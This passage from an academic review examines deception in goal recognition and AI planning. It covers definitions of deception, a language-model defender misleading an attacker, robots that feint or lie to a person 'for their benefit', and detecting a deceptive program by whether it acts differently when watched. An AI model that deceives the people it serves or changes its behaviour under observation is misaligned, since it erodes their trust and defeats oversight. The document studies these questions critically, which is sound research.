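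One formula can sometimes answer both questions. Miura and Zilberstein base one version of B on research by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), who found that people's ratings of an actor's possible goals correlated well with probabilities calculated using Bayes' rule. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the warned participants misjudged even honest routes early on, while the recogniser did not. A planner that deals with people therefore needs a model of their mistakes, which may be unrelated to how well the planner itself recognises goals.

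### Deception about facts, trust and emotions

A false belief about someone's goal is only one possible result of deception. *Inside Deception*, by Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, is a paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a workshop collection on how machines can reason about minds. It describes deceivers who repeat a falsehood through several channels and reinforce it by exploiting trust, ego, urgency or the apparent agreement of others. For example, a fraudster who says that a bank account is about to close may succeed even if the victim never considers the fraudster's goal.

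Observer-aware planning can represent some of this, because a type can be a fact about the actor as well as a goal. For example, a robot could show that it can handle an awkward block by lifting it and putting it down, or suggest that it can't by avoiding the block. Urgency and flattery are harder to include. They may make a person check less carefully without changing the person's hypotheses, so a planner would need to model how emotion changes B.

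Deception about facts can still depend on recognition. In *Playing Along* (2026), a language-model defender tries to steer the beliefs of an attacker seeking information. The attacker's prompt warns it about the defender's tactics. The defender may say that several people share the name the attacker asked about, list the possible entries and wait for the attacker to choose one. The choice reveals what the attacker already knows, and rejecting a false answer can do the same. The defender can then better judge which lie the attacker will believe. Here the defender infers the attacker's knowledge, so the link between recognition and deception extends beyond goals.

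### Whether deception requires intent

Philosophers usually count an act as deception only if it is deliberate. *Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2020) quotes a dictionary definition that leaves out intent, "to cause to believe what is false", and calls it too broad. Under that definition, an honest traveller would deceive an observer whenever the shortest route happened to lead past a decoy.

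*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, avoids the question of intent by looking at effects. It counts a signal as deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The receiver's response benefits the sender, or could do so.
2. The response is reasonable given what the receiver believes.
3. The receiver's belief differs from the sender's.

Suppose a convoy takes the shortest route to its destination, and an assassin who sees it pass a decoy waits at the decoy. All three conditions hold, so the convoy has deceived the assassin even if nobody in it knew the assassin existed. If a passenger's coffee break misleads an airport guard but cannot benefit the passenger, it doesn't count as deception. The definition in effect replaces intent with benefit. The third condition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's rather than with the truth,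 so someone who says something they believe is false may satisfy it even if the statement turns out to be true.

Price and colleagues' measure requires even less. It counts every inefficient action as deceptive, so a lost traveller would score as a deceiver.

Intent can have a fairly precise meaning for a planning program, whether or not the program has a mind. The program is trying to mislead if its reward depends on the observer's belief being false, but not if it would choose the same route with nobody watching, however misleading that route may be. An outside observer usually can't inspect the reward, but could compare the program's behavior when it has detected an observer with its behavior when it hasn't.

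Detecting deliberate deception is then a kind of goal recognition, with "mislead the observer" as an additional candidate goal. This makes the philosophers' definition more useful than the survey's for designing a recogniser, because only an actor that wants to mislead will change its behaviour when the observer changes. But the observer needs evidence of how the actor responds to being watched, which a single journey rarely provides.

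### What the AAMAS community report says

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the autonomous agents and multi-agent systems (AAMAS) research community, treats the two subjects separately. Of the five challenges it lists, understanding people is the first, and strategic influence and deception is the fourth. The report connects them by noting that the ability to reason about other minds supports both cooperation and deception.

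The report proposes largely different solutions for the two problems. For understanding people, it recommends plan and goal recognition and observer-aware planning. For deception, it recommends methods such as reputation systems, models of trust and the analysis of security games. It also suggests designing interactions in which honesty is the best strategy, so that nobody has to detect lies afterwards. For example, if the winner of a sealed-bid auction pays only the second-highest bid, bidders gain nothing by misstating what the item is worth to them. This resembles goal recognition design, which tries to make people's routes reveal their goals, but it removes the reason to deceive rather than the opportunity.

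Mirsky and colleagues illustrate the challenges with a personal assistant based on a language model. The assistant has to infer from past requests what its user wants. Other people may misstate their availability to get a more convenient meeting time. The assistant might itself influence the user by choosing which facts to present.

The report says that language models have succeeded on tests of reasoning about other minds, but that their performance depends on how the task is worded. A model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions but fail to keep it consistent or revise it when new evidence arrives. Mirsky and colleagues therefore propose using a language model to suggest interpretations and a separate, structured record to track the evidence and uncertainty for each one. BALI already does something similar when it infers what a person is cooking.

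So far, tests of these methods with language models have mostly used the model to help the observer. CLIPS used one to judge how people would phrase a request, and Mangalindan and colleagues' robot used one to infer a student's goal. None of the eight cases tests whether a cost-based recogniser can infer the goal of a deceptive language-model agent. *Playing Along* studies deception between language models, but in conversation, where a planner would have trouble calculating costs. An observer can count the wasted steps in a walk to D, but it is much less clear what the most efficient email for a given goal would be, or how much effort a misleading one wastes. The formula might be easier to apply to a deceptive language-model agent that uses software tools with known effects.

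### When a machine may deceive a person

A machine can use these methods to work out how to mislead someone, but not whether it should. Mirsky and colleagues call attitudes to an agent lying on its user's behalf "a separate normative question". The cases are still relevant to three of the arguments people might give: privacy, benefit and trust.

Privacy is a good reason to hide something. A person doesn't owe every observer an explanation of where they are going, and a machine acting for them can reasonably keep that private too. But privacy usually justifies hiding the truth more easily than showing something false. An assistant can decline to say why its user is busy on Tuesday without inventing a dental appointment. On the grid, an actor that walks up the middle protects its goal without suggesting a wrong one.

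The boundary is not always clear, because selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even if every statement is true. If the assistant mentions only the user's two busiest days, the other person may conclude that the whole week is full. Whether such selective disclosure is acceptable depends on what the other person loses by believing this, which the actor's entropy score doesn't measure.

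A machine might also deceive someone for their own benefit. A household robot could hide a birthday present, or tell someone on a diet that there is no cake left. The second case is much harder to defend, because the robot has to infer that the person wants to keep to the diet more than they want cake today, and it may be wrong. It could check most inferences about a person's goal by asking, but here an honest question would reveal that there is cake. This kind of deception therefore removes one of the best ways to find out what would benefit the person.

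The argument from trust is that deception makes a robot's later honest movements less informative. Suppose a person knows that a robot is always honest about where it is going. After its first step left from (5,0), the person gives R a probability of 0.88, and further steps soon make them almost certain. If the person learns that one journey in five is a feint, the probability after the same first step is only 0.73, and further steps cannot raise it above 0.80 while a feint remains possible. The person may therefore wait longer before getting out of the robot's way or helping with its task.

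This loss matters even if each deception is harmless, and it is easy to overlook in a single-encounter experiment. Mirsky and colleagues say that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum trust. A robot that deceives people to gain more trust fails that standard even if they never find out.

Consent can limit the damage deception does. People who watch a magician or play Ticket to Ride have accepted that others may mislead them, and they know when the performance or game is over. Security staff could agree to an exercise in which some robots follow deceptive plans. A robot that works with the same staff every day would need to make the end of the exercise just as clear, or the staff would have reason to doubt the robot during ordinary work.
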